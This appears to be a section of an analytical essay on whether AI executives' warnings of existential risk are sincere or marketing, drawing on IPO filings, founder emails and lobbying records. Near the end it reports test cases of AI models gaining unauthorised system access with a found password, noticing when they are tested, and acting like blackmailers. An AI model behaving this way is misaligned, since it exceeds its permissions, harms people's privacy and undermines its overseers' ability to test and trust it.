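But a founder has to sell donors and recruits on a plan long before there is a product. OpenAI also learned early that warning of danger attracts attention. In 2019 it announced that GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, but later released it. The Straits Times column says that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

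A more modest version of the sceptics' claim is that companies warn more loudly when they need money. In June 2026 Gary Marcus said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", an IPO being a company's first sale of shares to the public. A warning that coincides with a model launch is weak evidence for this claim, because launches are so frequent. Daily Sabah reports that both companies were releasing models roughly every four to six weeks. If a company launches a model every five weeks, a warning issued on a random day has an 80% chance of being within two weeks of a launch. A warning that coincides with a share filing is harder to dismiss as chance, since a company files for its first public sale only once.

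Still, the Hugging Face intrusion was another obvious cause of the louder warnings in September. 凤凰网 reports that Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, thought such incidents made it seem that companies didn't fully control their models, and didn't look like carefully packaged publicity.

The change in what executives warn about also doesn't fit well with the claim that the warnings are meant to sell shares. In April, less than two months before both companies announced their filings, The Straits Times column described doom-mongering about human extinction as passé, because executives had moved on to lost jobs and cyberattacks. If they had been using talk of extinction to sell shares, they would probably have kept it up as the sale approached.

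Marcus and Seymour also see different motives behind the companies' campaigns. Marcus thought the companies were responding to a public backlash, so they would want to look responsible, while Seymour thinks they want to look powerful. A critic who switches between these motives can explain any statement a company makes, including a reassuring one.

### People with nothing to sell

Hinton had left Google when he began warning the public, Bengio runs a nonprofit, and about half of the published researchers who answered AI Impacts anonymously put the risk at 10% or more. Stuart Russell, an academic, told AFP that governments might not act until there is a "massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster" (published in Prothom Alo as *Doomsday tech*). Company heads have heard the same arguments as these people and often trained in the same departments. This doesn't prove that they are worried, but it would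 be odd if a worry common in the field were missing among the people with the most advanced models.

People's interests don't predict their opinions very well. Guerrero-Saade advises OpenAI on risk and thinks the doomsday arguments are unsound. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage estimates of the chance of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that people can still manage the situation, though he wants governments to regulate AI.

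### What the speakers gave up

Coxon left Anthropic before he had earned the right to keep his shares. Ten weeks later the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. TechCrunch's Anthony Ha thought Coxon's sacrifice set him apart from executives who talk about risk and stay in their jobs. In 2025 Axios counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, including extinction. That is a small number for an industry with thousands of employees, but none of these departures is easy to explain as marketing.

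Evan Hubinger kept his job, but while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, he told the public that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Whether this put his employer at risk depends on how investors react to such news. Peck found them untroubled, but Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing.

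Anthropic's share sale doesn't show whether the warnings attract investors, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without them. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It charged $83 a share after first suggesting $70 to $78, so the warnings clearly didn't scare buyers away, and one could argue that they helped. But the company's valuation was half a trillion dollars below the $2 trillion it had reportedly been seeking in September, which could be used to argue the opposite.

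OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June but later postponed it. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that the sale wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were mounting, the Los Angeles Times reports. If OpenAI were stoking fear of AI to attract investors, it would be unlikely to cite that fear as a reason to delay the sale. However, safety is a more flattering reason than, say, falling behind a competitor.

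Anthropic has also lost business over a principle. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to agree that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is evidence that the company sometimes puts other things before revenue, though the dispute was not about extinction.

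### Private emails and anonymous figures

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' private words public. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland decided that he had sued too late, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that lawyers showed the court emails, diary entries and text messages. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails.

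In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of their project. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to agree before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

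Altman's private emails are about as serious as his blog posts from that year. But he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and whose money and support he wanted, so the emails were also a kind of sales pitch.

The emails also confirm that the founders thought a great deal about presentation. Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter on regulation. Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal mainly to the researchers they hoped to hire, and Musk wrote that its "whole point" was to attract talent. Musk and Altman each drafted opening paragraphs, which Musk said everyone would read. In both versions they promised to benefit humanity and admitted that the pay was low, but they did not mention extinction or loss of control. This suggests that they did not see fear as a good recruiting tool.

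In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* in which he also said that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology, but he didn't mention recruitment. The founders told the public about the danger but not about the self-interest, which is nearly the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts.

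A few people wrote these emails, years before ChatGPT. The lawyers chose their exhibits for a dispute about a charity, and ABC News reports that the judge warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. So the emails are good evidence that some founders had these worries early on, but weak evidence of what company heads believe in 2026. The evidence for that year includes Coxon's claim that executives sound more frightened in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* gives this claim some support. Its reporters say they talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But these people knew they were talking to reporters, which may have affected what they said.

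Anonymous risk estimates aren't clearly lower than signed ones. The median in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%, which is the bottom of the ranges that Hinton and Amodei have given under their own names, and a quarter of the answers were at or above the top of those ranges. But this compares a broad group of published researchers with two men whose estimates are famous partly because both men are worried. A proper test would be to ask the same people twice, once by name and once anonymously.

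### Companies that warn and keep racing

The sceptics' best evidence is what the companies do. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing the company to potential shareholders. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the process it had warned about in June, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

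Anthropic also said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That seems very little for a company whose head has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. But that week may not have been typical, and safety research may need more people and fewer chips than other research.

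Anthropic's promise to pause has also weakened. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules, the company promised to halt development if it couldn't control the risks of its models. It removed this pledge in February 2026. AFP reported its argument that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do by itself.

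This argument isn't fully convincing, because Anthropic already believed it had less cautious rivals when it made the pledge. Perhaps it hoped they would make similar promises and they didn't, or perhaps the promise was easy to make while a pause seemed unlikely. Either way, outsiders should rely less on the company's other voluntary promises. But a company can break a promise about a danger and still believe the danger is real.

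Racing alone can't show whether a company believes its warnings, because both kinds of company would race while their rivals did:

| Situation | A company that believes its warnings | A company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep racing | Races, if it thinks they would do worse | Races |
| A government proposes rules for everyone | Supports them, if they look workable | Opposes them, unless they hurt rivals more |
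| The company has a long lead | Slows down | Carries on |

No company has clearly had a long lead in recent years, so lobbying is the most useful test, and OpenAI has done poorly on it. In 2024, the year after Altman called for licences, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It argued that such rules should be left to the federal government. That view is respectable in principle, but Congress wasn't close to passing such a law. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

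The companies asked for more in 2026, when Amodei proposed compulsory testing and a waiting period after each large improvement. Sacks would probably see this as another attempt to hold back competitors, but a waiting period would delay the leading companies and give the others time to catch up. Compulsory testing fits his theory a little better, since a small firm would notice the cost more, though any firm that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

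On balance, the companies' record, particularly Anthropic's, fits a belief that rivals would do worse at least as well as it fits disbelief in their own warnings. But that belief doesn't guarantee good judgement, because every company in a race can sincerely think it is more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. Altman thought in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and Coxon says that people at Anthropic now believe nobody else will act responsibly.

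### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, Nolan reports. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

This is a weaker admission than it seems, even though a company selling shares has every reason to sound safe. American law requires companies to describe the important risks, and it lets investors sue if a prospectus leaves one out. Companies face no comparable penalty for listing a danger that never arrives, and they don't have to say how likely it is, so their lawyers list nearly everything. Amodei's public estimates made this risk especially awkward to omit, because an unhappy shareholder could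 have quoted them in court.

The length of the warnings is also weak evidence that they are sincere. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section ran to about 70,000 words, compared with about 16,000 in Meta's prospectus. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used about 50,000. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Many of Anthropic's pages are about ordinary business problems, such as enormous computing bills.

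The law doesn't fully explain Anthropic's warning. SpaceX, which owns an AI company, sold shares in June 2026, and its head, Musk, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20%. Yet SpaceX evidently gave no comparable warning, since Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Anthropic's lawyers may have been more cautious, or the company may have wanted to include the warning.

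Even if Anthropic wanted to mention existential risk in its prospectus, it did so only briefly, Mowshowitz found, and it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He concluded that Anthropic was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company and was playing the danger down "quite a lot". He wants AI companies to sound more alarmed, so he may be quick to notice when they don't. Still, if fear sold shares, we would expect Anthropic to have given investors its strongest warnings.

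The prospectus is better evidence on matters of fact, because investors can also sue over false statements. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and looked at someone's personal information. The company said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but admitted that models may notice when they are being tested. A reader can take these statements fairly literally, whatever Anthropic's directors think about extinction.

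### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

People can have motives other than sales for exaggerating the danger. A safety researcher's salary depends on somebody thinking the problem is serious, and Bengio's nonprofit expects money from governments that presumably think so. Someone in that position would find it hard to announce that they had been wrong. Critics of the warnings have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end, and a writer known for exposing hype would lose readers by concluding that the claims weren't exaggerated.

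People who work together can also make one another more afraid. If Guerrero-Saade is right that talk of doom attracts a certain type of recruit, a company that uses it will end up staffed by people who believe it, and its marketing will have produced sincere warnings. But these colleagues would have arrived with similar views and then reassured one another that the views were sensible, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for those views than agreement among as many strangers. Samuel Marks's observation that senior staff worry most could reflect what they know, or how long they have spent among such colleagues.

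People in the field also have strong reasons to play down the danger. A bank that wants customer-service software would rather not hear that the supplier's models have behaved like blackmailers in tests. Politicians can punish pessimism, and Sacks's complaint about fear-mongering spread widely within an administration that was also a customer of the industry. Academics fear looking foolish. Because a 2% chance of extinction sounds more sober than 60%, a scientist who believes 60% may say 20% or decline the interview.

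These pressures vary between workplaces. A researcher at Anthropic who thinks the talk of extinction is silly may not say so to colleagues, and a researcher who is frightened of extinction may keep quiet in a laboratory where the senior people laugh at the idea.
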